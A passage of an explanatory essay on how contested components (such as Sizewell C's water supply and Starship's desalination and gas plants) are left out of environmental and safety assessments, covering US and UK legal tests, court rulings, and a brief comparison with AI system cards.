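# Omitting contested components from environmental and safety assessments to protect a main approval

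## What an assessment covers, and how a component is left out of it

Large projects and hazardous products usually need permission, which usually rests on a written assessment. A power station needs planning consent, which requires a study of its environmental effects. An airliner needs a certificate, which requires its maker to show that the design meets the safety rules. The main approval is the decision that lets the project or product go ahead. A component is any part, function, use or setting of the project or product that the assessment could include or leave out.

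An assessment sometimes goes ahead without a component that is uncertain or strongly opposed. When authorities assess the parts of one project separately, so that no assessment covers the whole, environmental lawyers call it project splitting, segmentation, piecemealing or salami-slicing. A function of an aircraft or a feature of an AI system can be left out in a similar way. A component may be missing because nobody has designed it yet, another authority is responsible for it, a legal definition excludes it, or somebody fears that including it would lead to the application being refused. These reasons are hard for an outsider to tell apart, because the document omits the component in every case.

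### Three kinds of assessment

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects, which the authority must consider before it gives consent. In Britain and the EU, the developer normally writes up the results in an impact statement. In the US, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) makes the federal agency whose permit or money the project needs responsible for producing the statement. The applicant may still write it under the agency's supervision, according to the *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, a non-binding model for other agencies from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. The agency keeps control of the scope, the list of components, effects and conditions that the statement covers.

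NEPA puts no limit on how much harm a project may do. Dobkin (2025) explains that it requires agencies to take a "hard look" at the effects and make a transparent decision. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) list the required contents: the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing), the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. Any power to refuse the project comes from another statute, such as one on railways or pipelines. So when a US statement omits a component, officials and the public lose information, but the agency would not necessarily have refused the project if the component had been included.

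A safety certification review checks whether a product meets a fixed set of requirements. The manufacturer produces most of the evidence: drawings, calculations, test results and an analysis of what could fail. The authority decides which requirements apply and can withhold the certificate if the product does not meet them, but it depends on the manufacturer for its knowledge of the design. A reviewer who does not know that a function exists, or has an out-of-date account of it, cannot include it properly in the review.

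A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's published report on the capabilities, risks and safety tests of an AI model or product. The developer writes the card and chooses the tests, usually based on its own safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks it tests for and which safeguards each risk level requires. The developer also decides whether to release the system. Outside testers may take part, mostly at the developer's invitation, but they generally cannot stop a release. Most AI release decisions therefore have no outside approver, with exceptions such as diagnostic software that needs clearance as a medical device. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test and document them, but not to obtain a licence before release.

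This makes the comparison with a planning consent imperfect. Where no outside authority has to agree, a gap in a system card cannot help secure approval. It can still spare the developer's own decision-makers an awkward result and keep that result from customers, journalists and legislators.

### Six ways a component drops out

The examples in this list are invented.

1. The proponent withdraws the component from the project. A quarry company takes an asphalt plant out of its application and asks for the pit alone.
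2. The proponent or the authority defers the component to a later assessment, after the main approval. A city approves a hospital now and leaves the hospital's waste incinerator to a study two years later.
3. Someone treats the component as a separate project. A builder applies for 400 houses in March and, in June, with a statement of its own, for the road that serves only those houses.
4. A legal definition or a risk category excludes the component. An inspection rule defines a lift as the car, the shaft and the cables, so the inspector never tests the software that opens the doors.
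5. The assessor assumes that the assessment of something else already covers the component. A company gives its chatbot the power to send e-mails and relies on safety tests from the time when the chatbot could only write text.
6. The proponent does not disclose the component to the reviewer. A maker of insulin pumps leaves a routine that changes the dose at low battery out of its file for the regulator.

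A component can be left out of an assessment in more than one way at once. For example, an authority may call an access road a separate project and also assume that the highways department will study it. Non-disclosure is somewhat different, because the other methods give a reviewer or an objector at least a chance to notice the gap and ask about it.

If the quarry company withdraws the asphalt plant and has really given it up, the assessment can rightly leave it out. There are no effects left to study, and the objectors have won something. But if the company still means to build the plant and has only removed it from the application, the assessment describes a project the company does not intend to build. The application alone rarely shows which is true. Better evidence is whether the rest of the project can work without the plant, whether the company keeps the land, contracts or design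 for it, and whether a new application for it follows soon after the approval. Even this evidence can mislead, because a company may honestly abandon a plan and take it up again when prices change.

### What splitting does to the decision

Suppose a project costs 60 to build and brings a benefit of 100, but only with a component that does 50 in damage. An authority that assesses the whole project finds a net benefit of 100 − 60 − 50 = −10 and refuses approval.

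If the authority assesses the main part alone, it leaves out the damage, calculates 100 − 60 = +40, and approves. The company then builds the main part and spends the 60, which it can't get back whatever the authority decides about the component. Approving the component now brings a benefit of 100 and damage of 50, so it looks worth +50 and the authority approves that too, although the total for the whole project is still 100 − 60 − 50 = −10.

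Considered separately, the decision to approve the component is correct. The money has already been spent, so refusal would leave a loss of 60, while approval leaves a loss of 10. The authority made its mistake when it approved the main part, because it counted a benefit that depends on the component but left out the damage the component would cause.

In general, with benefit B, building cost C and damage D, splitting turns a refusal into an approval whenever D is between B − C and B, which here means between 40 and 100. The width of that range equals the building cost, so the range grows as more money goes into the main part first. If the damage is above 100, the authority refuses the component even at the late stage, and the company has spent 60 on something useless. A company that takes that risk seriously has its own reason to find out early whether the component will be approved.

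If the neighbours bear the damage of 50, the company gains 40 when the whole project goes through and 0 when the authority refuses it. The company therefore has a motive to split the project even though the total is negative, but this is not evidence that any particular company acted on that motive.

The calculation so far assumed that everyone could know the damage in advance, but the usual argument for deferral is that nobody knows it yet. Suppose the damage is equally likely to be 50 or 10. If the company builds without knowing which, the total is −10 or +30, an average of 10. If the authority finds out first, it refuses the project when the damage is 50, for a total of 0, and approves it when the damage is 10, for a total of +30. The average is then 15. Finding out first is therefore worth 5, and deferral is better only if finding out would cost more than 5 in survey fees, delay or both.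 It may well cost more, because some effects can be measured only once the design is final or excavation has begun.

Deferral in this sense still puts the component into the sum. An authority that approves without knowing has counted the average damage of 30 and arrived at +10. An authority that leaves the component out has counted 0 and arrived at +40. So a provisional estimate, even a poor one, separates an honest postponement from an omission. (Real impact statements do not reduce to one number, of course, and under NEPA an agency may lawfully approve a project whose total is negative.)

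### The legal tests

For most of NEPA's history, US agencies used a definition of connected actions that the Council on Environmental Quality wrote into its 1978 rules. The Council's *40 CFR 1508.25* (2016), the section on scope as it stood that year, described connected actions as closely related and therefore belonging in the same impact statement. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another that might need an impact statement, if one could not or would not proceed unless the other went ahead earlier or at the same time, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. The project in the worked example meets the second condition because there is no point in building the main part without the component.

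Courts and agencies often approached the same question by asking whether a part had independent utility, meaning that it would be worth building even if nobody built the rest. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) cites the Federal Highway Administration's requirement that a road project have logical end points, have independent utility and leave the choice of alternatives open. A bypass between two existing main roads would pass, but half a bridge would not. The condition about alternatives matters because a finished stretch of road, even one that is useful by itself, can determine where the next one must go. The hard cases are parts that have some use alone but that no one would build on that scale without the rest.

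These tests were meant to catch what US courts call improper segmentation. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes it as dividing a project into separate actions to avoid a fuller review of the whole. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington found improper segmentation in the review of a gas pipeline whose owner had applied for four connected upgrades one after another.

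The European Court of Justice interprets the EIA directive, the EU law that makes these assessments compulsory, in light of its purpose. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999) it held that a member state may not set size thresholds that let developers avoid assessment by splitting a project into small pieces. In *Commission v Spain* (2004) it applied the same reasoning to a 13-kilometre section of a much longer railway on the Mediterranean coast. If a short section counted as the whole project, a state could avoid assessing any long line by building it in short sections.

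The rule has stayed in force in the UK since Brexit. English courts largely let the consenting authority decide how much "the project" includes. Relevant factors are whether the parts have a common owner, whether the authority decides on them at the same time, whether one needs the other to function, and whether each could stand alone. These factors can conflict, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled against the authority in a case about a bridge at Ashchurch but for the authority in a case about the water supply of the Sizewell C nuclear power station.

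An authority that accepts two projects as separate can still assess their cumulative effects, which are the combined effects of a project and other existing or planned projects. For example, a second quarry in a valley may be a separate project with a separate owner, but its lorries use the same road as the first quarry's. Kranz and Perls record that US rules required some analysis of this kind from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 through 2024.

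In tiering, an agency first assesses a whole programme in general terms, then assesses its later parts in follow-up documents. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's template, an agency may rely on the programme-wide document for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information arise, and for longer if it re-examines the analysis and records why it still holds. Unlike plain deferral, tiering requires the general document to cover every part at least in outline. In the worked example, this would have given a rough estimate of the damage before anyone spent the 60. Tiering fails when an agency leaves a subject out of the general document, to be assessed in the follow-up, and then treats it as settled in the follow-up.

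### Seven County v. Eagle County

The leading US decision on how much an assessment must cover is now *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 May 2025. The case arose from a plan for an 88-mile railway linking the oilfields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The line would let producers send more of the basin's waxy crude oil to distant refineries, many of them on the Gulf Coast. In May 2020 a coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that authorises new railway lines, to approve the project.

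The Board completed its impact statement in August 2021 and approved the line some months later, with conditions to reduce environmental harm. The statement covered the railway's construction and operation, but did not analyse in detail what the extra drilling would do in the basin or what the extra refining would do to communities on the Gulf Coast. Eagle County in neighbouring Colorado and several environmental groups went to court over these omissions, among other complaints.

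In August 2023 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled largely for the challengers and set aside parts of the statement and of the approval. The court reasoned that the Board had to study the effects of drilling and refining, even though it regulated neither, because more oil production was the line's "undisputed purpose" and the Board could reject the line if its environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits.

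The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five. Much of his opinion concerns how far courts should defer to agencies. An agency preparing an impact statement makes many choices of fact and policy about how far to look, and he wrote that courts should accept those choices if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness.

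The majority also limited NEPA to the effects of the proposed action, which Kavanaugh called the project at hand. It treated an oil well or a refinery as a separate project that breaks the chain of proximate causation, the legal term for a cause close enough to carry responsibility. This applied even though the drilling was foreseeable and some of it would not happen without the railway. The Board had no authority over drilling or refining, and other agencies did. An agency could therefore draw a "manageable line" around the project at hand. The majority also expressed concern about delay, saying that opponents had turned a modest procedural duty into a means of blocking construction.

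Some distant effects still fall within that limit because they are effects of the project itself. The majority gave the examples of run-off that harms fish many miles downstream and emissions that drift into other regions.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result with a simpler argument. In her view, an agency need not study an effect if it could not lawfully change or reject the project because of that effect. A railway is a common carrier and must accept lawful freight from anyone. The Board could not turn down a line because of what customers would do with the oil, so studying those consequences could not have informed its decision. She disagreed with the appeals court about how much power railway law gave the Board to refuse a line. If the Board had been able to refuse on those grounds, her reasoning would have required it to consider the drilling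 unless the link was too remote, while the majority's reasoning would still have allowed it to leave the drilling out.

Critics have concentrated on causation. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts the proposed action as a sensible starting point, since the statute uses those words. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* compares the ruling with the Court's law on who may sue. If the Board had refused the railway, the owners of oil rights in the basin could have sued, and the justices would readily have traced their loss to the refusal. Yet the Court treated the same chain of events as broken when it ran from the approval to the drilling. A defender of the ruling can answer that the two tests serve different purposes, since one determines who has enough at stake to sue and the other limits what officials must study. That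 explains why the tests might differ, but not why the required study should stop just short of the drilling that people wanted the railway to serve.

Both opinions rest partly on the assumption that other authorities will review the drilling and refining later. Kranz and Perls object that the majority offered no evidence for this, and that such review becomes less likely as Congress and the agencies exempt more projects from it.

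In Seven County, the wells and refineries belonged to other companies, and the railway's sponsors had not cut them out of a larger application, so it was not a typical splitting case. The ruling leaves the older cases on improper segmentation standing. But Kranz and Perls point out that courts now treat how far a project extends, and which projects are separate from it in time and place, as questions of fact on which they defer to the agency. An agency that divides one company's scheme into two "separate projects" will probably ask for the same deference. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously describes a departure from the earlier practice as possible but "not a given".

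Agencies reacted quickly. Within about a week, the Department of the Interior issued its impact statement for an enlarged coal mine in Montana. The department said it had no duty to analyse the burning of the coal, which it did not control, and had kept some of this analysis only because staff had already done the work.

### What US agencies' procedures now say

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA rules, including the binding definition of connected actions, with effect from April 2025. It made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026, and each agency now works from its own procedures. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, the Council's chairman, Scarlett (2025), advises agencies that they need not analyse other projects that are separate in time or place, lie outside their authority or would have to be started by a third party. An agency that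 still finds such an analysis useful should record this and explain where it set the limits of the analysis.

The accompanying template keeps the term "connected actions", but only as something an agency may consider when it sets the scope. The old wording about interdependent parts of a larger action now appears under "related actions", which applies where several federal agencies must each approve part of one scheme. They choose a lead agency, which determines the scope of the project at hand.

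The Department of the Interior sets out its concept of connected actions in a handbook. According to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), the concept largely follows the 1978 rules but clarifies that the analysis concerns the federal action and not independent activities by others. Another law firm, Van Ness Feldman, describes the agencies' new definitions of connected actions as narrower and reports that cumulative impacts are no longer a separate category. Both accounts can be right if the old conditions remain but apply to fewer actions. A private well that needs no federal permit would then not count as a connected action, however closely it depends on a federal road.

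Environmental groups have contested these changes. Earthjustice, a legal charity, told the Department of Agriculture that its approach to segmentation and connected actions was inappropriate. Several commenters asked the Department of the Interior to put its procedures back into regulation, because a handbook is harder to enforce. Interior replied that the law was changing fast and that it wanted flexibility. It says the handbook binds only its own bureaus.

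## Sizewell C nuclear power station: the water supply left to a later assessment

Sizewell C is a two-reactor nuclear power station under construction on the Suffolk coast in eastern England, with a planned output of 3,340 megawatts. The sea will provide its cooling water, but it also needs up to 2,800 cubic metres of drinking-quality water a day, according to the High Court's judgment on the station's consent, *R (Together Against Sizewell C Limited) v Secretary of State* (Holgate, 2023). The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses reactors, told the planning inspectors that the station could not start operating without a permanent supply of this water. A minister still gave the station consent in July 2022, when nobody knew where the water would come from.

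The Environment Agency classes the area as seriously water stressed, according to the developer's leaflet on water scarcity (Sizewell C, 2023).

### How the station got its consent

The main approval for a project of this size in England is a development consent order. A panel of inspectors, the Examining Authority, examines the application and advises a minister, who decides. The developer, Sizewell C Ltd, applied in May 2020. It left the permanent water supply out of its application because it expected the local water company to provide that supply. Northumbrian Water, which trades in the area as Essex & Suffolk Water, was to lay a 28-kilometre main from its treatment works at Barsham to the town of Saxmundham and send surplus water through it.

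This plan failed during the examination, which ran from April to October 2021. In July the developer still told the inspectors that the water would come from Northumbrian Water's spare capacity. Northumbrian Water replied that it did not have enough and that new infrastructure would take until September 2026 at the earliest. The developer then proposed a temporary plant to desalinate seawater during construction. The permanent supply depended largely on how much water could safely be taken from the River Waveney, and the modelling of this was unfinished when the examination closed.

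Natural England, the government's statutory adviser on nature, objected to leaving the assessment of the water supply until later. In October 2021 it called the supply a fundamental component of the station's operation and warned that if the developer left linked parts of the project to other consent procedures, their combined effects on protected habitats might be missed or played down.

On 23 February 2022 Northumbrian Water's solicitors wrote to the minister with the results of the modelling. The company could not meet the region's forecast demand, including the station's, from existing resources. It was considering importing water from a neighbouring company, removing nitrate at Barsham, reusing treated wastewater, desalination and, after 2035, building new reservoirs. It would choose among these in its next water resources management plan, a document that every water company must renew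 at least every five years. It was due to submit its options to the government by October 2022. The two companies had already agreed on 2032 as the latest date for the full supply.

The Examining Authority delivered its report two days after that letter. It found that, apart from the water supply, the station's benefits strongly outweighed its harms. But it would not recommend consent for the application as it stood, and called the water supply a matter "of such magnitude that it should not be left unresolved to a future date". Even if the supply counted as a separate project, the Authority wanted the cumulative effects assessed before the decision. It also raised the possibility that nobody would find a sustainable source and the finished station would be unable to run.

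The minister seemed at first to agree that he needed to know more. In March he asked the developer for enough detail to reach a conclusion on the cumulative effects of the different permanent water supply options, and asked whether the temporary desalination plant could supply the station for its whole life.

The developer replied on 8 April that the source "does not need to be known" for the consent. Northumbrian Water had a legal duty to plan for the region's demand, the developer argued, and its plan would go through an environmental assessment of its own. The source might change during the station's life anyway. If Northumbrian Water failed to find one, a permanent desalination plant could meet the full demand. (In January 2021 the developer had ruled out desalination on the site.)

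On 20 July 2022 the minister gave consent against the inspectors' advice. He treated the station and its water supply as separate projects because they had different owners and needed decisions at different times, and because Northumbrian Water had to write its plan whether or not the station went ahead. He saw a "reasonable level of certainty" that the company would find a supply before the first reactor started. He accepted the developer's assessment that the water main from Barsham would have no significant additional effects, since the work would mostly follow existing roads and boundaries and would not stay long in any one place. He left the source of the water to later assessment and gave the whole subject neutral weight.

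### The campaigners' case and the courts' answer

Local opponents formed a company, Together Against Sizewell C, to challenge the consent. They relied mainly on the Habitats Regulations, which protect the most important wildlife sites. An authority may approve a project only if it is sure that the project will not damage such a site. The one exception is a project that has no alternative and must go ahead for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". Sizewell C had already needed this exception, because construction noise and disturbance might harm the marsh harriers on the neighbouring marshes.

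The campaigners argued that the power station and its water supply were a single project, because the station could not run without water, and that the minister therefore had to assess them together. Even if they were separate projects, the campaigners argued, he had to assess their cumulative effects before giving consent. They said that if the water supply was assessed later, no authority would refuse it to a nuclear station that was already being built.

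Holgate rejected the claim in June 2023. In December, Lindblom, Andrews and Lewis (2023) dismissed the appeal in *R (Together Against Sizewell C Ltd) v SSESNZ*. The judges asked only whether the minister's view of the project's extent was irrational or rested on irrelevant considerations, and found that it was neither irrational nor based on such considerations. The appeal judges added that they would have defined the project's extent in the same way.

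The courts treated the permanent water supply as a separate project partly because it did not depend on the station. The station needs the water, but Northumbrian Water had to find new sources for Suffolk in any case. Holgate observed that parts of a single project would normally depend on each other. The appeal judges noted that the developer could build the station, though not operate it, before the permanent supply was ready.

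The courts also found that the plans for a permanent water supply were not definite enough to assess. Northumbrian Water had not published even a draft of its plan, and the permanent desalination plant was hypothetical because the developer was not proposing to build it. Whatever scheme the water company chose would get its own assessment, which would include any cumulative effects with the station. Natural England had warned that this later assessment might miss things, but Holgate gave the warning little weight because Natural England had not explained why that would happen. The same law would apply, and Natural England itself would check the documents.

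Both courts worried about the consequences of the campaigners' argument. Nearly every development needs water, electricity and sewers. If a utility's future works counted as part of each development that would use them, every applicant would have to wait for the utility to choose any new source it needed. Holgate feared "sclerosis in the planning system", a phrase from an earlier ruling. The campaigners' barrister replied that his case concerned one power station, but the appeal judges saw no difference in principle between its need for water and that of any other development.

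This is a serious point in a dry region, because a rule that made all applicants wait would also hold up housing and hospitals. But in the letter of March 2022, the minister had asked only for an account of the effects of each candidate source before the water company chose one. That would have taken some work and caused a limited delay. Neither judgment really explains why such a duty would paralyse planning, although Holgate doubted that a useful assessment was possible so early.

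Neither court found that the developer had deliberately split the project. Holgate pointed out that the uncertainty over the water supply emerged only after the developer had applied for consent, and the campaigners' barrister conceded on appeal that this was not a true case of salami-slicing. So the record does not support a claim that the developer left the water supply out to protect the consent. The Supreme Court later refused the campaigners permission to appeal.

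### Whether a later assessment could refuse the water

The appeal judges did not accept that approving the station first would make it harder for regulators to refuse a water scheme later. They had no evidence that regulators would neglect their duties. They also reasoned that if regulators counted the station's benefits in favour of a damaging water scheme, they would have to count the station's harms as well. The judges considered the prospect of a finished station without water "speculative and theoretical".

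This answers a charge of bias, but even a perfectly fair regulator will find approval easier to justify than the minister would have in 2022. By the time the regulator decides on the water, much of the harm will have happened, including the disturbance of the marsh harriers during construction, and a refusal will not undo that. The money will also have been spent, while all of the electricity will still be to come. The spent building cost changed the second decision in the worked example for the same reason.

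Holgate cited an earlier case in which planning permission for two sites created no presumption in favour of a road between them. But the permissions in that case did not depend on the road, and he accepted that Sizewell C does depend on water. His better argument was that the station does not depend on any particular supply. A regulator can refuse to let the company take more water from a sensitive river if recycled wastewater would do instead. The Habitats Regulations support such a refusal, because they forbid a damaging scheme when an alternative exists. Regulators can therefore realistically reject one source at the later assessment, but it seems very unlikely that they would reject all of them and leave a completed nuclear station idle.

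The minister therefore gave up the chance to refuse the station because of its water supply, but probably would not have refused it anyway. The inspectors thought the case for the station was strong in every other respect, the minister gave substantial weight to an urgent need for nuclear power, and the station had already passed the public-interest test despite the harm to the harriers. A fuller assessment in 2022 would more likely have affected the choice of water source or the conditions on the consent than the decision to approve the station.

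The developer also took on some risk. A water company can refuse a new commercial supply that would put at risk its ability to meet existing obligations or probable future obligations to households. The consent order requires Northumbrian Water only to use reasonable endeavours, and only once certain approvals are in place. If those approvals are never granted, the developer will need a further consent for its desalination plant.

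Assessing the water supply before approval would, however, have delayed the decision. The minister decided in July 2022, three months before the water company was due to submit its options. A short pause would have given him a draft, if the company kept to its timetable. Waiting for the approved plan and a signed supply agreement would have taken until early 2024, on the companies' estimate. The case for leaving the water supply to a later assessment is much stronger if the alternative was the longer wait than if it was a short pause.

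### The "bridge to nowhere"

The campaigners drew on a Court of Appeal ruling from February 2023, four months before Holgate's judgment. Andrews (2023), in *R. (on the application of Ashchurch Rural Parish Council)*, set aside planning permission for a road bridge over the main railway line between Bristol and Birmingham, near Tewkesbury in Gloucestershire. The borough council wanted the bridge for a planned garden town whose first phase would have about 3,180 homes. Local people called it the bridge to nowhere because no road led to it, and it would stand in a fenced field until somebody built the road and the houses.

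The council applied for the bridge alone because a government housing fund had offered it about £8.1 million, with a deadline for spending the money. In return, the council promised to use its best endeavours to build 826 homes. It then examined the likely effects of the bridge without the homes and concluded that no EIA was necessary.

The judgment shows that the council counted the benefits of the housing but left out its harms. In a report to the committee, the planning officer listed the delivery of the garden town and its homes among the benefits of the bridge, and advised that these benefits outweighed the harm to the setting of two listed buildings nearby. But the officer told the committee that the effects of the future housing were not material to the application. When councillors asked about traffic and the 826 homes, an official said that councillors could not consider them. The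 committee approved the bridge by ten votes to seven.

Andrews held that this was irrational. An authority may count the benefits of a later development, but if it does, it must also count the harms as far as it can estimate them. The council could do so at least roughly, because its transport consultants had already modelled the traffic from 826 homes and put the results in their report "for information".

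Andrews found that the council had made a second error by never asking whether the bridge was part of a larger project. The council had looked at the bridge alone because the housing plans were vague. Andrews said this confused what the project is with what effects it will have, and that difficulty in assessing the effects does not determine what the project is. She accepted that the council had applied early because of the funding deadline and the long lead time for work on a railway, not to avoid an EIA, but held that its good intentions were irrelevant.

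The minister treated Sizewell's water supply as a separate project partly because it was still unsettled. Andrews also sat on the Sizewell appeal, and she and her colleagues accepted that reason. Holgate had distinguished the case from Ashchurch in two ways. First, the minister, unlike the council, had asked whether the water supply was part of the project and had weighed several factors before answering. Second, some assessment of the larger scheme was possible at Ashchurch, whereas Sizewell had no chosen supply option to assess. The first difference is clear enough, though relying on it mainly rewards an authority for asking the right question. The second is more debatable, since Northumbrian Water had named its candidate options five months before the decision.

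The part of the Ashchurch ruling on benefits and harms arguably fits Sizewell C better than the part the campaigners relied on, which was what Andrews wrote about the extent of a project. The minister gave substantial weight to the station's electricity, which depends on the water, but neutral weight to the water itself. Against the benefit of the electricity, he could weigh the assessment of the water main from Barsham and the developer's opinion that permanent desalination was unlikely to have significant new effects. That makes his decision better than the council's in Ashchurch, which weighed nothing against the benefits. But the assessment of the main dealt with laying a pipe and contained little about whatever new source would fill it.

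### The Rochdale envelope

British planners have a standard way to assess a project whose details are still open, called the Rochdale envelope after a court case about a development in that town. The developer sets limits on the project, such as the maximum number and height of turbines in a wind farm. The assessor studies the worst case within those limits, and the consent holds the developer to them. In a passage that Andrews quotes, the judge in the Rochdale case reasoned that some projects evolve over years. The law requires as much knowledge as the developer can reasonably obtain, but does not rule out a project because full knowledge is unavailable at the start.

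Holgate called the campaigners' suggestion of a Rochdale envelope for the water supply "wholly unrealistic". The Rochdale case was about uncertain components within a project, and he had already decided that the water supply was not part of the Sizewell C project. The campaigners also had not shown how to set limits for several possible schemes, all of them away from the Sizewell site.

He was probably right about the regional schemes. A reservoir floods land, wastewater reuse changes the flow and quality of a river, and an import moves the problem to another company's area. No single worst case covers them all, though someone could have made a rough estimate for each.

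The permanent desalination plant, by contrast, could have stood on land that the developer controlled, as the campaigners' barrister pointed out. The developer knew the maximum demand and had already submitted plans for the temporary plant. The minister considered that plant's effects properly assessed. According to Sizewell C, the temporary plant could produce up to 4,000 cubic metres a day, well above the 2,800 that the operating station needs at its peak. An assessor could have taken the limits on seawater intake, salty discharge and building size from that design and applied them over the life of the station instead of a few years.

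The minister would then have known whether at least one supply had acceptable effects. The courts replied that nobody has to assess a scheme that has not been proposed. That rule is coherent, but the minister had cited the same plant as one of his reasons for expecting the station to get its water. He relied on the plant being available as a fallback and left the detailed study of its effects until later.

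### The water supply up to late 2026

In November 2023, a month before the appeal ruling, the developer announced that it would begin formal talks with Essex & Suffolk Water about helping to pay for a new water main. Sizewell C's *New pipeline to help deliver a secure and sustainable water supply* (2023) gives the expected route as Barsham to Saxmundham, the same route the minister had considered in 2022. The main would carry more water than the station needs, so that other customers could use the rest. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that the developer could not yet say how much it would pay.

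The new water sources are taking longer. Rayo's *New water systems planned for Essex and Suffolk under future supply plan* describes plans for pipelines between the region's water zones by 2028 and a wastewater reuse plant at Lowestoft by 2030. The water company was still considering replacing some of the reuse schemes with a winter reservoir, and a final analysis was due in 2026.

In September 2025 the government declared the recycling plant and its pipelines a nationally significant project, so they need their own development consent order, as the power station did. Suffolk County Council's *Essex and Suffolk Water* gives the plant's maximum output as 11 million litres a day, with two new reservoirs to store drinking water. Sizewell C's peak demand is about a quarter of that output. The council's description does not mention the station, but Northumbrian Water had included the station's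 needs from 2032 in its plan's demand forecast.

The declaration settled who would decide on the recycling plant but did not approve it. So more than three years after Sizewell C got its consent, a large part of the region's new water supply still had to go through its own examination. This supports the minister's case in one way, because waiting for a fully approved source would have delayed the station for years. But the later assessment is also taking place in the circumstances the campaigners predicted.

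Construction is well under way. In August 2026 the Environment Agency opened a consultation on the developer's request to pump groundwater from the main construction area into the sea (Environment Agency, *Sizewell C Limited, NPS/WR/047455*, 2026). *The secret purpose of Sizewell C* (Brown, 2026) describes workers in October digging a trench 50 metres deep and about a mile long for an underground wall around the site. The engineers expect to pump the enclosed ground dry around 2029, three years before the agreed deadline for the permanent water supply.

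## Starship at Boca Chica: the infrastructure withdrawn after public comment

Starship is a reusable rocket that SpaceX builds and launches at Boca Chica, on the Gulf coast of Texas. Beaches, wetlands, state parks and parts of a national wildlife refuge surround the launch site. The main approval is the licence SpaceX needs from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch there. The FAA's draft assessment of September 2021 included a desalination plant, a gas pretreatment system, a gas liquefier and a power plant. SpaceX withdrew all four before the FAA published the final assessment in June 2022.

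### A short assessment or a full one

A US agency must prepare an environmental impact statement only if its action would significantly affect the environment. To find out, it can start with a shorter study called an environmental assessment. If the agency concludes that the effects would not be significant, it issues a finding of no significant impact instead. It can also issue this finding for a project that would otherwise have significant effects, if it requires measures, called mitigation, that reduce them enough.

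The FAA prepared a full environmental impact statement for Boca Chica in 2014, when SpaceX planned to launch its smaller Falcon rockets there. SpaceX built the site but used it from about 2019 to test Starship prototypes instead. The FAA allowed this under the 2014 statement. Orbital launches of the full-size rocket went beyond what the statement covered, so the FAA began a new review in late 2020.

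At first a second impact statement seemed likely. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the early exchanges in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration*, his 2025 ruling on a challenge to the assessment. In June 2020 an FAA employee wrote that the agency planned to prepare an impact statement. That month a US Fish and Wildlife Service employee also said the review should be a full one, and a year later the Texas Parks and Wildlife Department recommended a full review. The FAA instead let SpaceX write an environmental assessment under its supervision. The assessment was programmatic, so the FAA could tier later ones from it.

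The FAA (2021) published the draft on 17 September. The plans also included a second orbital launch pad and two integration towers, about 490 feet tall, for assembling the rocket, according to the news site Space Explored (2021). SpaceX had already built one of the towers, although the FAA had warned that it might not approve the tower. The draft treated this tower as if it did not exist, so that the money already spent on it would not influence the review.

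By 1 November the FAA had received about 17,000 comment submissions. It classed most of them as expressions of preference or as out of scope, but some commenters accused the FAA of segmenting the project, and several asked for a full impact statement that would include cumulative effects. One commenter wrote that gas-processing and desalination plants typically need an impact statement even as stand-alone projects (FAA, 2022).

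### What SpaceX withdrew

The FAA's *Executive Summary* of the final assessment gives a technical reason for each withdrawal:

- The desalination plant would have supplied water for a deluge system, which floods the launch pad during a launch. SpaceX had not decided whether to use one, but if it did, it would bring the water by truck.
- The gas pretreatment system would have purified methane for fuel. SpaceX had improved its Raptor engines so that they could burn methane of ordinary commercial quality.
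- The liquefier had become unnecessary for the same reason.
- The power plant would have supplied the other three, so SpaceX no longer needed it.

The summary says more generally that SpaceX removed the plants in response to "public and agency comments and other developments". The FAA's *Appendix I. Responses to Public Comments* (2022) cites "public comments and other corporate decisions". Neither document explains how much the comments mattered compared with engineering reasons.

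SpaceX also reduced its planned launch operations but increased the maximum thrust of the rocket's first stage from 61.7 to 74 meganewtons. The FAA calculated that the added thrust would make launches less than one decibel louder.

On 13 June 2022 the FAA issued a finding of no significant impact, on condition that SpaceX carry out about 75 mitigation actions. These included shielding lights from the beach, limiting road and beach closures, and hiring an environmental firm to monitor habitat restoration after an explosion. Some had little to do with wildlife. For example, SpaceX had to pay for five signs about local history, according to *FAA Gives Qualified Environmental Thumbs Up for Starship Launches*, an article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com.

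The FAA acknowledged that without mitigation some effects would be significant and it would have to prepare an impact statement. It named visual effects, effects on parks and refuges, and the loss of wetlands. Construction would permanently fill about 17 acres (7 hectares) of wetlands, and the FAA relied on SpaceX to obtain a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers and replace the wetlands it destroyed. But two months earlier the Corps had withdrawn SpaceX's application because the company had not supplied required information. SpaceX could not begin the construction without the permit, although an FAA spokesperson said it did not need the permit to launch.

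The FAA left out two other activities that commenters had connected with the launches. It treated SpaceX's rocket factory as part of existing conditions, because the factory needed no federal approval and could send rockets elsewhere. It treated an electricity cooperative's plan to upgrade a power line as a separate project, because the line would serve other customers and SpaceX had already launched prototypes without the upgrade. Both arguments rely on independent utility. The power line argument seems sound, but the factory argument is weaker, because the FAA itself listed closeness to the factory among SpaceX's reasons for choosing Boca Chica.

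### Whether the withdrawal prevented a full impact statement

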